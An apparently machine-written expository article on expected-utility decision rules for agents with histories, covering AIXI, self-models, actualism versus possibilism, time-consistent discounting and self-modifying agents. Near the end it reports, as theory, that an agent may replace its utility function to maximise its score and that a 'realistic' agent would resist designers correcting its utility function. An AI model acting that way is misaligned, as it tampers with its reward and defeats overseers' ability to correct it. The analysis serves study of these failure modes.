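# Choosing each action by expected utility given the agent's own history

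## The decision rule and its parts

In decision theory, the expected utility of an action is a weighted average: take every outcome the action might have, measure how good each one is, and weight it by its probability. An agent that maximises expected utility picks an action for which this average is as high as it can be. An agent that acts many times over also has a record of what has happened so far, and for such an agent the rule becomes

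$$a \in \arg\max_{a'} \; \mathbb{E}[U \mid h, a'].$$

Here $h$ is the history of the agent's own past actions and observations, $a'$ ranges over the actions available to it now, and $U$ is utility. For each available action, the agent supposes that it takes that action now and calculates the resulting expected utility. It then takes an action with the highest expected utility.

Philosophers have argued about the one-shot version of this rule since the 1960s. Computer scientists use the repeated version to define ideal learning agents, the best known of which is AIXI, introduced by Marcus Hutter in 2000. In the rule, the agent's own actions appear to the right of the conditioning bar, with the evidence. Most of the rule's problems arise because the agent chooses its actions but also conditions on them as if they were facts it had learned about the world.

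### Actions, percepts and policies

The agent and its environment take turns. At step $t$ the agent takes an action $a_t$ and receives a percept $e_t$, which is an observation, often with a numerical reward. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, use this setup, with finitely many possible actions and percepts, as does most of the literature on universal agents. The history before step $t$ is the string $h = a_1 e_1 a_2 e_2 \dots a_{t-1} e_{t-1}$, which is empty at the first step.

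A policy $\pi$ is a function from histories to actions. A deterministic policy returns a single action for each history, while a random policy returns a probability for each action, $\pi(a \mid h)$, from which the agent draws its action. Everitt and colleagues consider only deterministic policies, but *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) allows random ones.

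A policy specifies an action for every history the agent might encounter, including those that never occur, so even small problems have many policies. In an example from the textbook section *Sequential Decisions*, someone hears a weather forecast (sunny, cloudy or rainy) and then either takes an umbrella or leaves it. With two possible actions for each of three forecasts, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 policies. A second example, about whether to check for smoke and whether to call for help, has 1,024.

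### Utility

In the general case, the utility function $U$ assigns a value to a complete history, from the first action to the last percept the agent cares about. Papers restrict this in different ways. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) applies $U$ to an entire infinite sequence of percepts. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) gives each finite history a score between 0 and 1 and discounts later scores using weights with a finite sum.

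The upper limit on the scores matters because without one the agent may have no expected utility to maximise. De Blanc considers an agent whose hypotheses include every computable environment and proves that if $U$ is unbounded, the expected utility of every policy is undefined. The proof relies on some further assumptions, one of which de Blanc calls "not-so-plausible".

Most formal work uses a special case in which utility is a sum over percepts. Everitt and colleagues give the agent a fixed lifetime of $m$ steps and let it care about $u(e_1) + \dots + u(e_m)$ and nothing afterwards. Meulemans and colleagues let the interaction run for ever and discount the rewards $r_k$:

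$$(1-\gamma)\sum_{k=t}^{\infty} \gamma^{\,k-t} r_k, \qquad 0 \le \gamma < 1.$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of the same reward now. The factor $1-\gamma$ in front keeps the total between 0 and 1 when each reward is in that range.

Writing utility as a sum is convenient, but it restricts the preferences an agent can have. Suppose an agent will visit two places and wants to see both the sea and the mountains, but places no value on a trip that visits the same one twice. Fixed points for "sea" and "mountains" can't represent this preference. If two visits to the sea total zero, each is worth zero, and the same holds for the mountains, so the mixed trip also totals zero. A utility function over whole histories can give the mixed trip a higher value. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) was the first paper to claim a rigorous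 treatment of a general class of utility functions in the history-based setting.

### What the conditional expectation means

Write $\rho$ for the agent's beliefs, a probability distribution over complete histories. For an agent with a finite lifetime,

$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid h, a] = \sum_{\omega} \rho(\omega \mid h, a)\, U(\omega),$$

where $\omega$ runs over the complete histories. Poole and Mackworth (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Lecture 9.2*, give the same formula for a single decision, with possible worlds in place of histories.

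To condition on $h$ and $a$, the agent discards every complete history that does not begin with $h$ followed by $a$, then divides the probabilities of the rest by $\rho(ha)$, the probability of that beginning, so that they add to one. If the beginning had probability 0.02 and one complete history starting with it had probability 0.005, that history now has probability 0.25. If $\rho(ha) = 0$, the division is impossible, so an agent that is certain it will not do $a$ has no expected utility for $a$ to compare with those of other actions.

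The expression $\arg\max$ stands for the set of actions with the highest expected utility. Usually the set has one member. If three actions have expected utilities of 10, 10 and 4, it has two, and the rule permits either. This is why careful authors, including Wyeth and Hutter (2025) in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, write "$\in \arg\max$" instead of using an equals sign. To choose between tied actions, an agent needs a further convention, such as taking the first action on a list or tossing a coin. Changing the scale of $U$, by doubling every utility or adding 100 to each, doesn't change which actions are in the set.

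### Self-model and environment model

A distribution over histories contains beliefs about two quite different things, what the agent will do and what will happen to it. The chain rule of probability pulls them apart. If $h_i$ is the history before step $i$, then

$$\rho(a_1 e_1 \dots a_t e_t) = \prod_{i=1}^{t} \rho(a_i \mid h_i)\; \rho(e_i \mid h_i, a_i).$$

Meulemans and colleagues call the first factor, $\rho(a \mid h)$, the self-model and the second, $\rho(e \mid h, a)$, the environment model. Any joint distribution over histories can be factored this way if the conditional probabilities exist, whatever process the agent thinks generates the histories.

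The policy is what the agent does at each history, and the self-model is what the agent expects itself to do. An agent can assign an action probability 0.3 and then take it because the decision rule selects it. To evaluate how well a policy $\pi$ would do according to the agent's beliefs, Meulemans and colleagues replace $\rho(a_i \mid h_i)$ with $\pi(a_i \mid h_i)$ in the product above and leave the environment model unchanged.

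Wyeth and Hutter also go in the opposite direction, starting from an environment model alone and attaching any action probabilities to it, such as an equal chance for each action. The result is a joint distribution over histories, so an environment model does not constrain the self-model paired with it.

Predicting percepts can also be far harder than predicting actions. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which the environment is one hidden bit. Action 0 resets the bit by a fair coin toss, action 1 leaves it alone, and each percept is a noisy reading of it. A percept predictor that must handle any sequence of actions needs infinitely many internal states, because the noisy readings accumulate over endless runs of action 1 and produce infinitely many different probabilities for the bit.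 The environment can instead be coupled to a simple controller with three memory states, which resets the bit, holds it once or twice, and resets it again. Finite models can then predict both the controller's actions and the whole interaction, since the long runs never happen.

To apply the decision rule, the agent needs an expected utility for every action on the list, including the ones it would never take. However, a compact model that fits everything the agent normally does may have no usable probabilities for an action outside its habits.

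### Mixtures and Bayes' rule

An agent that does not know its environment can keep several hypotheses going at once. Let each hypothesis $\nu$ give its own probabilities for percepts, and let $w(\nu \mid h)$ be the agent's weight on $\nu$ after history $h$, with the weights adding to one. The agent's environment model is then a mixture, the weighted average

$$\rho(e \mid h, a) = \sum_{\nu} w(\nu \mid h)\, \nu(e \mid h, a).$$

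When the agent does $a$ and receives $e$, Bayes' rule gives the new weights:

$$w(\nu \mid hae) = w(\nu \mid h)\, \frac{\nu(e \mid h, a)}{\rho(e \mid h, a)}.$$

A hypothesis gains weight if it gave the percept a higher probability than the mixture did, and loses weight if it gave a lower one. If it gave the percept zero probability, its weight drops to zero and stays there. AIXI is an agent that uses this kind of mixture over all environments whose probabilities a computer can approximate from below, with more initial weight on the simpler ones.

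These two formulas use the action only as a condition for predicting the percept, so taking $a$ does not by itself change the weight of any hypothesis. This is appropriate only if the hypotheses describe the environment and not the agent.

### Dualistic and embedded agents

The last two formulas describe a dualistic agent, which is modeled as separate from its environment and affects it only through its actions. Everitt and colleagues note that this is accurate for a program playing chess or a video game. Wyeth and Hutter compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons without supposing that the game is simulating the player. To evaluate its next action, a dualistic agent needs $\rho(e \mid h, a)$ and a plan for its later actions, but no self-model.

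An embedded agent is part of the world about which it has beliefs. Its hypotheses are about that whole world, so each of them gives probabilities to the agent's actions as well as to its percepts. In the version that Meulemans and colleagues work out, the weights therefore move twice in each cycle. They move first when the agent acts,

$$w(\nu \mid ha) = w(\nu \mid h)\, \frac{\nu(a \mid h)}{\rho(a \mid h)},$$

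and again when the percept comes in, by the same rule as before but starting from these new weights. If every hypothesis gives the action the same probability, the fraction equals one and the first move does nothing. Otherwise the agent has learned something about the world from what it did.

The difference affects the agent's predictions, even though the ideal embedded agent described by Meulemans and colleagues plans with $\rho(e \mid h, a)$ alone, as a dualistic agent would, and ignores its self-model while planning. They consider the objection that one could split each hypothesis into an agent half and an environment half, discard the agent halves, and mix what is left. Their counterexample shows that this mixture does not in general make the same predictions, because it has lost the first of the two moves. One can still build a dualistic agent that behaves identically by giving it a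 single hypothesis equal to the finished $\rho(e \mid h, a)$, but that agent is certain about its environment, while the original was unsure which world it was in.

An agent's size also limits how exactly it can model its environment. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency* that an agent larger than its environment can hold an exact model of it, but an agent inside its environment would need a model that includes a model of itself, as large as the whole agent. Everitt and colleagues use a more modest model, which puts whatever the agent cannot observe, including facts about its own make-up, into a hidden state $s$ that may influence both its actions and its percepts.

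### Jeffrey's formula

The one-shot ancestor of the rule comes from Richard Jeffrey's book *The Logic of Decision*, first published in 1965. With no history to take into account, and with $U(s, a)$ for the utility of doing $a$ in state $s$, Jeffrey's expected utility is

$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid a] = \sum_s \rho(s \mid a)\, U(s, a).$$

Leonard Savage's older formula, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Decision Theory*, uses the unconditional probability $\rho(s)$ where Jeffrey's uses $\rho(s \mid a)$. Savage's states are features of the world that the agent cannot control, so he uses one set of probabilities for all actions, while Jeffrey lets the probabilities vary with the action.

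A chapter of lecture notes, *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, has a good example of why one might want that. A student is wondering whether to study for an exam. Studying and passing is worth 1 to her, studying and failing −8, passing without having studied 5, and failing without having studied −2. If she passes, she is better off not having studied (5 against 1). If she fails, the same (−2 against −8). So with any fixed probability of passing, Savage's formula favours idleness, which is absurd, since studying is how one passes. Suppose she thinks she will pass with probability 0.9 if she studies and 0.2 if she does not. Jeffrey's formula gives

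$$0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times (-8) = 0.1 \quad \text{for studying,}$$
$$0.2 \times 5 + 0.8 \times (-2) = -0.6 \quad \text{for not studying,}$$

and she should study. Savage's defenders can reply that "pass" and "fail" were never proper states, because the student has some control over them, and that with better-chosen states the old formula gets this right too. That is true, but finding suitable states is then extra work. Jeffrey's formula gives the same answer however one divides up the possibilities, as long as each division together with the action settles everything the agent cares about. One can even use the outcomes themselves as the states. The sequential rule does exactly this with complete histories, and adds $h$ to the conditions.

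The drawback is that $\rho(s \mid a)$ reflects any correlation between action and state, whether or not it is causal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Causal Decision Theory* gives this as the reason to replace $\rho(s \mid a)$ with a causal probability. Evidential and causal decision theorists disagree mainly about whether to do so.

### A small case worked through

A walker comes to a plank bridge over a stream. The hidden state $s$ is whether the bridge is firm or rotten, and the walker initially assigns probability 0.75 to its being firm. The walker taps the planks and hears a dull thud. Firm planks give a dull thud with probability 0.2, and rotten ones with probability 0.9.

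| Hidden state | Prior | Probability of a thud | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm | 0.75 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.4 |
| Rotten | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.225 | 0.6 |

The two products add up to 0.375, the probability that the walker's mixture assigned to the thud beforehand. Dividing each product by 0.375 gives the posterior.

The history is now $h$ = (tap, thud), and the walker can cross or take a detour. Crossing a firm bridge leads to the percept "dry", crossing a rotten one to "wet", and the detour leads to "late" in either state. Nothing the walker does afterwards matters. Let the complete history be worth 10 if it ends in "dry", 0 if it ends in "wet" and 5 if it ends in "late". The environment model averages over the hidden state:

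$$\rho(\text{dry} \mid h, \text{cross}) = 0.4 \times 1 + 0.6 \times 0 = 0.4.$$

So the expected utilities are

$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid h, \text{cross}] = 0.4 \times 10 + 0.6 \times 0 = 4, \qquad \mathbb{E}[U \mid h, \text{detour}] = 5,$$

and the walker takes the detour. Before the tap, crossing stood at 7.5 against the same 5, so the one percept reversed the choice. At a posterior of exactly 0.5 the two actions would tie. And if tapping had cost the walker one unit of utility, every total would be lower by one and the choice would be the same.

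The calculation contains an assumption that is easy to miss. The weight of 0.4 on "firm" is the walker's probability given $h$, whereas the rule calls for the probability given $h$ and the action. The two agree here only because the walker's inclination to cross has nothing to do with the state of the planks. Say the self-model gives crossing a probability of 0.3 in both states. Then

$$\rho(\text{firm} \mid h, \text{cross}) = \frac{0.4 \times 0.3}{0.4 \times 0.3 + 0.6 \times 0.3} = 0.4,$$

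and the 0.3 cancels. (The table makes the same assumption about the tap.) With 0.3 in one state and 0.6 in the other, nothing would cancel, and the walker's view of itself would enter the sum through the action it is considering. It would enter a second time if the walker had further choices to make on the far bank. The complete histories would then contain those actions too, and the walker could not take the average without some view about the actions still to come.

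## How later actions enter the calculation

Unlike the walker's choice at the bridge, most actions leave the agent with more choices that matter, so their expected utility depends on what the agent does later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) traces moral philosophers' standard example to a 1978 essay by Holly Smith. A graduate student asks Professor Procrastinate to review a paper before a job talk. If the professor accepts and writes the review, the student will get a first-rate job offer. If she declines, the student will find a mediocre reviewer and get a second-rate offer. If she accepts but never writes the review, the student will get no offer.

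Let these outcomes be worth 10, 5 and 0. Declining then has an expected utility of 5. Accepting has an expected utility between 0 and 10, and nothing in the story so far narrows it down.

The general formula has the same gap. With two actions left, $a$ now and $a'$ later,

$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid h, a] = \sum_{e} \rho(e \mid h, a) \sum_{a'} p(a' \mid hae) \sum_{e'} \rho(e' \mid hae, a')\, U(haea'e').$$

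The environment model supplies both factors written $\rho$, but not $p$, the probability that the agent will do $a'$ once it has reached $hae$. The agent can assume that at later steps it will maximise what it maximises now, follow a policy it already knows, or behave as its self-model predicts. Each assumption gives a value of $p$ and so determines the expected utility.

### Expectimax and AIXI

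Suppose the agent expects to choose its later actions the way it chooses this one, by maximising the same $U$ with the same beliefs. Then $p$ gives probability 1 to the best later action, and the sum over $a'$ becomes a maximum. Write $Q^*(h,a)$ for the expected utility of an action after a history, and $V^*(h)$ for the expected utility of the history itself. Then

$$V^*(h) = \max_{a} Q^*(h,a), \qquad Q^*(h,a) = \sum_{e} \rho(e \mid h,a)\, V^*(hae).$$

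At a complete history $\omega$ the agent has nothing left to choose, so $V^*(\omega) = U(\omega)$, and she works backwards from there. Once Procrastinate has accepted, writing is worth 10 and not writing is worth 0. Accepting is worth the maximum of these, 10, so she accepts.

Computer scientists call this calculation expectimax because it alternates expectations over percepts with maxima over actions. The calculation grows quickly with the number of steps. With two actions and two possible percepts at each step, ten steps produce $4^{10}$ complete histories, or over a million.

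AIXI is expectimax with a very broad mixture as its environment model. Let $K(\nu)$ be the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment $\nu$. AIXI gives $\nu$ an initial weight proportional to $2^{-K(\nu)}$, so each extra bit of description halves the weight. At step $t$, with a lifetime of $m$ steps, it takes an action $a_t$ that attains the outermost maximum in

$$\max_{a_t} \sum_{e_t} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} \big(r_t + \dots + r_m\big) \sum_{\nu} 2^{-K(\nu)} \prod_{i=1}^{m} \nu(e_i \mid h_i, a_i).$$

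The product starts at $i = 1$, so it includes the percepts that AIXI has already received. This applies Bayes' rule without the division, which would only rescale every action's value by the same factor. No computer can carry out the calculation exactly.

The formula has no probabilities for AIXI's own actions. It uses maxima instead, which predict those actions correctly if AIXI goes on to maximise the same sum with the same beliefs. Procrastinate's case is difficult because she may not write the review even though she now thinks writing it is the better choice.

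### Later actions from a known policy or a prediction

If the agent knows that it will follow a policy $\pi$ from the next step on, it can use $\pi$ for $p$. The recursion becomes

$$V^{\pi}(h) = \sum_{a} \pi(a \mid h)\, Q^{\pi}(h,a), \qquad Q^{\pi}(h,a) = \frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\sum_{e} \rho(e \mid h,a)\,\big[\gamma_t r_t + \Gamma_{t+1} V^{\pi}(hae)\big].$$

*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) uses this version, which covers almost any discount weights $\gamma_1, \gamma_2, \dots$ with a finite sum. $\Gamma_t$ is the total weight from step $t$ onwards, so $\gamma_t/\Gamma_t$ is the share of the remaining weight that falls on the present reward. With geometric weights, this share is always $1-\gamma$, and the bracket reduces to $(1-\gamma)r_t + \gamma V^{\pi}(hae)$.

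If Procrastinate's policy is never to write reviews, accepting is worth 0 and she should decline.

An agent that applies this method afresh at every step may mispredict its own actions. It predicts that it will follow $\pi$ from the next step on, but at that step it will maximise again and may depart from $\pi$. As long as every step uses the same utility function and discount weights, the agent still does at least as well as it would have by following $\pi$, because it only replaces an action of $\pi$ with one that is at least as good. It can then adopt the improved policy as its new prediction and repeat the process until it finds no more improvements.

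An agent that is unsure what it will do can use its self-model, setting $p(a' \mid hae) = \rho(a' \mid hae)$. This is the literal reading of $\mathbb{E}[U \mid h,a]$ when $\rho$ is a distribution over complete histories. If Procrastinate thinks she would write the review with probability $q$, perhaps because she has learned it from her own record, then

$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid h, \text{accept}] = 10q + 0\,(1-q) = 10q.$$

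She should accept if $q$ is above 0.5 and decline if it is below. Accepting is worth 3 at $q = 0.3$ and 8 at $q = 0.8$. Expectimax sets $q = 1$, while the policy of never writing sets $q = 0$.

With the same numbers, a promise she could not break would guarantee her 10, while without it she gets the larger of 5 and $10q$. The promise is therefore worth $10 - \max(5, 10q)$ to her, which is 5 if she is unreliable ($q \le 1/2$) and falls to 0 as $q$ approaches 1.

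An agent can also have a self-model and plan with maxima anyway, as the ideal embedded agent of Meulemans and colleagues does.

### Actualism and possibilism

Philosophers discuss Procrastinate's case as a question about moral obligation. In the usual version, she could accept and write the review, but if she accepted, she would not write it. Possibilists hold that she ought to accept, because accepting is part of the best series of acts she can perform over her life. Actualists hold that she ought to decline, because declining would actually turn out better than accepting. The two sides can agree about what she is able to do, but they disagree about whether her future failure to write counts when she decides whether to accept.

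In expected-utility terms, the possibilist assigns accepting a value of 10, and the actualist assigns it 0. Expectimax gives the possibilist's answer here, but does so by predicting that she will write. If that prediction were true, the actualist would give the same answer.

Most writers on the case assume that there is a fact about what Procrastinate would do, which means setting $q$ to 0 or 1. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they do so to simplify the exposition, and the dispute remains without the assumption. *Probabilism* offers an open-future alternative to both views and claims that this alternative resolves the conflicting intuitions.

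Acting on the possibilist's verdict can produce the worst available outcome, however bad that outcome is. Possibilists reply that Procrastinate has an unconditional obligation to accept and write the review, and a conditional obligation to decline, given that she won't write it. A friend who knows her habits would surely advise her to decline, but Fred Feldman argues that this does not refute possibilism, because the best advice is sometimes false. For example, if lives depend on a child turning right, and he always does the opposite of what he is told, one should tell him to turn left.

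Christopher Woodard gives a version with no moral element. Smith would benefit from a trip, but he is afraid of flying and would not board the plane, so buying the ticket seems foolish. Michael Zimmerman replies that boarding is within Smith's control, so he still ought to buy the ticket and board. Even if that is right, Smith has to decide about the ticket now, and if he buys it he will lose the money. For an agent that wants to choose its next action well, Woodard's example is strong evidence that predicted failures should count in the calculation.

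The main complaint against actualism is that it excuses people too easily. Procrastinate escapes an obligation to help the student because she is unreliable. In a much worse case, a murderer will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today, though he could refrain on both days. Actualism implies that he should kill one today. This is a serious objection to actualism as a theory of duty, but it has less force against using predictions in an expected-utility calculation. One can assign accepting a low value and still blame Procrastinate for the unreliability that makes it low.

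Possibilism can also be lenient. Travis Timmerman and Philip Swenson imagine Apathetic Andy, who could spend tonight playing video games or reading Peter Singer, and could give money to charity tomorrow in either case. He would give only if he had read Singer. Playing games and then giving is among the best courses of action open to him, so possibilism permits the games. Expectimax also permits them, because it gives both evenings the same value. With a self-model that correctly predicts Andy's behaviour, reading gets the higher value.

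In a 1986 paper, Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter accept that Procrastinate ought to decline and also ought to accept and write the review, though she cannot do both. In a passage quoted in *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), they argue that she can still do everything she ought to do. On their view, she ought to decline only because she would not write the review if she accepted. If she did accept and write it, she would have no obligation to decline.

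*The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009) quotes a distinction between how to evaluate options and which options to compare. The decision rule compares only the actions available at the present step. "Accept and write" is not one of them, because Procrastinate can accept today but can write only at a later step, when the rule is applied again. Similarly, Holly Smith's version of actualism first determines which immediate act is best, then considers what can follow it.

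### Time consistency

A policy is time consistent if its planned later actions are the ones the agent will still prefer when it reaches them. Everitt and colleagues trace time inconsistency to bad planning, in which the agent wrongly anticipates its own actions. For a deterministic policy, their condition is

$$\pi(h) \in \arg\max_{a} Q^{\pi}(h,a) \quad \text{for every history } h.$$

The same policy $\pi$ appears on the right side of the equation as the agent's prediction of its later actions and on the left as what the agent does. A policy that satisfies the equation is a fixed point, meaning that if the agent predicts $\pi$ and then applies the decision rule at every history, the rule gives back $\pi$.

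If there is a last step, the agent can find a fixed point by backward induction. At the last step there are no later actions to predict, so the agent can compare the available actions and record the best one for every history. It then moves back one step, using those choices to predict its later actions, and repeats this until it reaches the present. If the utility function stays the same throughout, this procedure is expectimax.

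Backward induction also works when the agent's preferences change. Suppose Procrastinate knows that when the review is due, she will value writing it at 10 but a free weekend at 12, so she will take the weekend. Today she cares only about the student, so accepting a review she won't write is worth 0 to her, and she declines. A plan to accept and write would be worth 10 by today's standards, but it is not a fixed point, because she would not carry it out.

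### Discounting and planning horizons

Preferences can also change because of the way an agent weighs the future. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, let the agent use a different list of weights at each step. Write $d^k_t$ for the weight that the agent gives at step $k$ to a reward at step $t$. They prove that a system of weights is time consistent in every environment exactly when, for each $k$, there is a number $\alpha_k$ such that

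$$d^k_t = \alpha_k\, d^1_t \quad \text{for all } t \ge k.$$

For its preferences to stay consistent, the agent may rescale all its remaining weights as it ages, but it must not change their proportions. Rescaling does not affect its choices, because multiplying every value by the same positive number does not change which is largest. To see why the proportions must stay fixed, suppose the agent chooses between one reward at step $t_1$ and another at step $t_2$, with sizes that leave it indifferent at step 1. If the ratio of the two weights is different at step $k$, the agent is no longer indifferent. A suitable small change in one of the rewards then makes it prefer one at step 1 and the other at step $k$.

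Many people prefer \$110 in 31 days to \$100 in 30 days, but \$100 today to \$110 tomorrow. Hyperbolic discounting, which divides a reward by $1 + \kappa \times \text{delay}$, can produce this reversal. With $\kappa = 1$ per day, the delayed \$100 is worth about 3.2 and the delayed \$110 about 3.4, so the agent prefers the \$110. Thirty days later they are worth 100 and 55, so it prefers the \$100. Under geometric discounting, each extra day multiplies the value by the same factor $\gamma$, so the choice between the two sums stays the same as time passes.

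If weights depend only on how far away the reward is, geometric discounting is the only time-consistent kind. Robert Strotz had already proved this in continuous time. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955), he points out that a date can also matter for reasons other than its distance. He might look forward to drinking champagne on 26 September because the day is near, or because it is his birthday. His birthday stays on the same date as time passes, so giving it extra weight causes no inconsistency.

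That leaves many possible schedules. An agent with a fixed lifetime, which gives weight 1 to every step up to $m$ and 0 afterwards, is time consistent. An agent that always looks the same number of steps ahead is not, because at each step it starts to count a reward that it previously ignored. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) describes another time-consistent schedule, power discounting, with weight $t^{-\beta}$ on step $t$ and $\beta > 1$. Under this schedule, the agent becomes more far-sighted with age. With $\beta = 2$, it gives a reward ten steps away a quarter of the weight of a present one at step 10, and 98 per cent at step 1,000.

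Small departures from consistency do little damage. Lattimore and Hutter prove a bound on the loss, measured by the agent's weights at step 1. The bound depends on how much the weights change from step to step, so rounding errors in a geometric schedule are harmless. Game-playing programs that search to a fixed depth are formally inconsistent, but Lattimore and Hutter think serious trouble is rare because most strategic games lack the kind of rewards that cause it.

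### Naive and sophisticated planners

Strotz also asks what a person with inconsistent preferences will do. Someone who does not notice the inconsistency makes the best plan by today's preferences, then abandons it tomorrow and makes another. Strotz calls this person a spendthrift, and later economists call him "naive". A person who notices it can bind himself in advance, or can choose the best plan among those he will carry out. Economists now call someone who plans with this foresight "sophisticated".

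Strotz thought precommitment was common. He cited savings clubs with poor returns and his own choice to receive his academic salary over twelve months instead of nine, although he could have earned interest by taking it sooner. He thought people don't precommit more often because they are unsure what they will want or what chances they will have, so they are willing to give something up to keep their options open.

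An example from Lattimore and Hutter compares the rewards from each approach. At step 1, an agent can take a reward of 4 and get nothing afterwards, or take a reward of 1 and then choose at step 2 between getting 3 at that step and getting 1 at that step followed by 3 at step 3. At step 1, the agent gives rewards at the three steps weights of 2, 1 and 2. At step 2, it gives rewards at that step a weight of 3 and rewards at step 3 a weight of 1.

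| Rewards | Value at step 1 | Value of the rest at step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 0, 0 | 8 | – |
| 1, 3, 0 | 5 | 9 |
| 1, 1, 3 | 9 | 6 |

The naive agent aims for the 9 in the bottom row. But at step 2 it prefers the immediate 3, so it ends up with 5 by its original weights. The sophisticated agent foresees this and takes the 8. It would get 9 if it could bind itself to the bottom row, so at step 1 it would give up as much as one unit of value for the ability to do so.

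If the tempting reward in the middle row falls from 3 to 1, the sophisticated agent knows it will choose the last row at step 2, so it gives up the 4 and gets 9. It gains even though the change only made one of its options worse. This can't happen to an agent that maximises with a single list of weights. Lattimore and Hutter use a version of this example to prove that backward induction is sometimes not equivalent to maximising with any single list.

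### The prize that keeps growing

A naive agent can also end up with nothing. Suppose it can collect a prize only once, and the prize is worth $t$ if collected at step $t$. At each step, the agent cares only about the rewards at that step and the next. Collecting now is worth $t$, and collecting at the next step is worth $t + 1$, so it waits. It makes the same comparison at every later step, so it always plans to collect at the next step and never does.

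Lattimore and Hutter use a prize of $t/(t+1)$, which keeps every reward below 1, and get the same result. An agent with geometric discounting does collect the prize. With a prize of $t$ and $\gamma = 0.85$, the value $0.85^t\, t$ is highest at $t = 6$, so the agent plans at step 1 to collect at step 6, and it still chooses to collect when it reaches that step.

An agent with the two-step horizon that predicts itself correctly will also collect, but the condition for time consistency does not determine when. If it predicts that it will collect at the next step, waiting is worth $t+1$, so it waits. If it predicts that it will wait at the next step, waiting now is worth nothing within its horizon, so it collects. Collecting and waiting steps must therefore alternate. Exactly two deterministic policies satisfy this. The agent gets 1 if it collects at odd steps and 2 if it collects at even steps.

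Backward induction is no help in choosing between them, because there is no last step to start from. Adding a deadline makes the answer unique but rather arbitrary, because the agent's first action then depends on whether the deadline falls on an odd or even step, even if that step is far beyond its horizon. The agent would collect at the deadline, so it would wait one step before, collect two steps before, and so on back to the start. With a deadline at step 1,000, it waits at step 1 and takes 2 at step 2. With a deadline at step 1,001, it takes 1 immediately.

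Lattimore and Hutter prove that a consistent policy always exists under their assumptions, by taking problems with later and later deadlines and picking out a subsequence of solutions that converges. In this example, the solutions for even deadlines converge to one policy and those for odd deadlines to the other. They suggest that the agent at step 1 should wait, since it moves first and does better under the even policy. But this works only if the agent at step 2 expects its next self to wait, because if it expects its next self to collect, it will wait too. Lattimore and Hutter call the question of how an agent might settle on one policy surprisingly understudied, and treat it as a reason to use time-consistent weights.

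### When an action changes the agent

So far, the agent's later choices have depended on its preferences and its history. An agent that can edit its own program can also change those choices directly. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, model this by giving each action two parts. One part affects the world, and the other selects the policy or utility function that the agent will have at the next step.

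Let $u$ be the agent's present utility function and $\pi$ the policy under evaluation. Let $u'$ and $\pi'$ be the utility function and policy that the agent will have after action $a$. The paper compares three ways to evaluate $a$:

$$Q^{\text{hedonistic}}(h,a) = \sum_e \rho(e \mid h,a)\,\big[u'(hae) + \gamma V^{\pi}(hae)\big],$$
$$Q^{\text{ignorant}}(h,a) = \sum_e \rho(e \mid h,a)\,\big[u(hae) + \gamma V^{\pi}(hae)\big],$$
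$$Q^{\text{realistic}}(h,a) = \sum_e \rho(e \mid h,a)\,\big[u(hae) + \gamma V^{\pi'}(hae)\big].$$

The $V$ in each line applies that line's rule to later steps. A hedonistic agent judges each later step by the utility function it will have at that point. An ignorant agent judges the whole future by its present utility function and predicts that it will keep following its present policy, however it modifies itself. A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but it predicts its later actions from the policy it will actually have.

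In one example, an agent plays chess through a text interface and finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function with the constant 1, the highest possible score. Suppose that $\gamma = 0.9$, that good play earns an average of 0.6 per step, and that a version of the agent with no interest in winning would earn 0.1. The agent makes a good move now whether or not it replaces its utility function.

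| Value function | Keep the utility function | Replace it with the constant 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | 6 | 1.5 |

The hedonistic agent makes the replacement. Everitt and colleagues prove that always doing so is optimal for this agent in any environment, because it guarantees the maximum total of $1/(1-\gamma)$. Afterwards the agent has no reason to play well, and in the worst case it cares only about surviving to keep receiving its score.

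The ignorant agent is indifferent, so it might make the replacement or damage its own circuits by accident. Everitt and colleagues note that agents built on a dualistic view, in which actions never affect the agent, are typically ignorant in this sense. Expectimax has the same problem if the environment model leaves out the change, because it calculates every later maximum as if the agent will still be there to maximise the original sum.

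The realistic agent does not change its utility function. More generally, if its first policy is optimal by the realistic value function, then every policy it later switches to will choose actions that are optimal by the original utility function, at all the histories it reaches. It may still rewrite itself in harmless ways, for example to run faster. *Model-based Utility Functions* has an earlier result of this kind, for an agent that modifies itself only when it strictly gains from the change. Everitt and colleagues drop that condition, so their result holds however the agent breaks ties.

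The theorem assumes that the agent already knows how each action will change it. It does not cover interference with percepts, so the chess agent might still alter the program that reports whether it has won. Protecting the original utility function is also good only if that function was right. If the designers made a mistake in it, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct it. If they meant the utility function to change as the agent learned, the agent may rewrite itself to stop learning. It may also remove any exploration they built in, because random actions usually lower expected utility.

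The result also relies on geometric discounting. If a realistic agent has the changing weights from the table of three reward sequences and can choose its own policy for step 2, it will install one that passes up the immediate reward of 3 and waits for step 3, because that raises its value at step 1 from 8 to 9. This is Strotz's precommitment carried out by self-modification, and the agent has a reason to do it because its later self would otherwise choose differently.

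## What the agent's own actions tell it about the world

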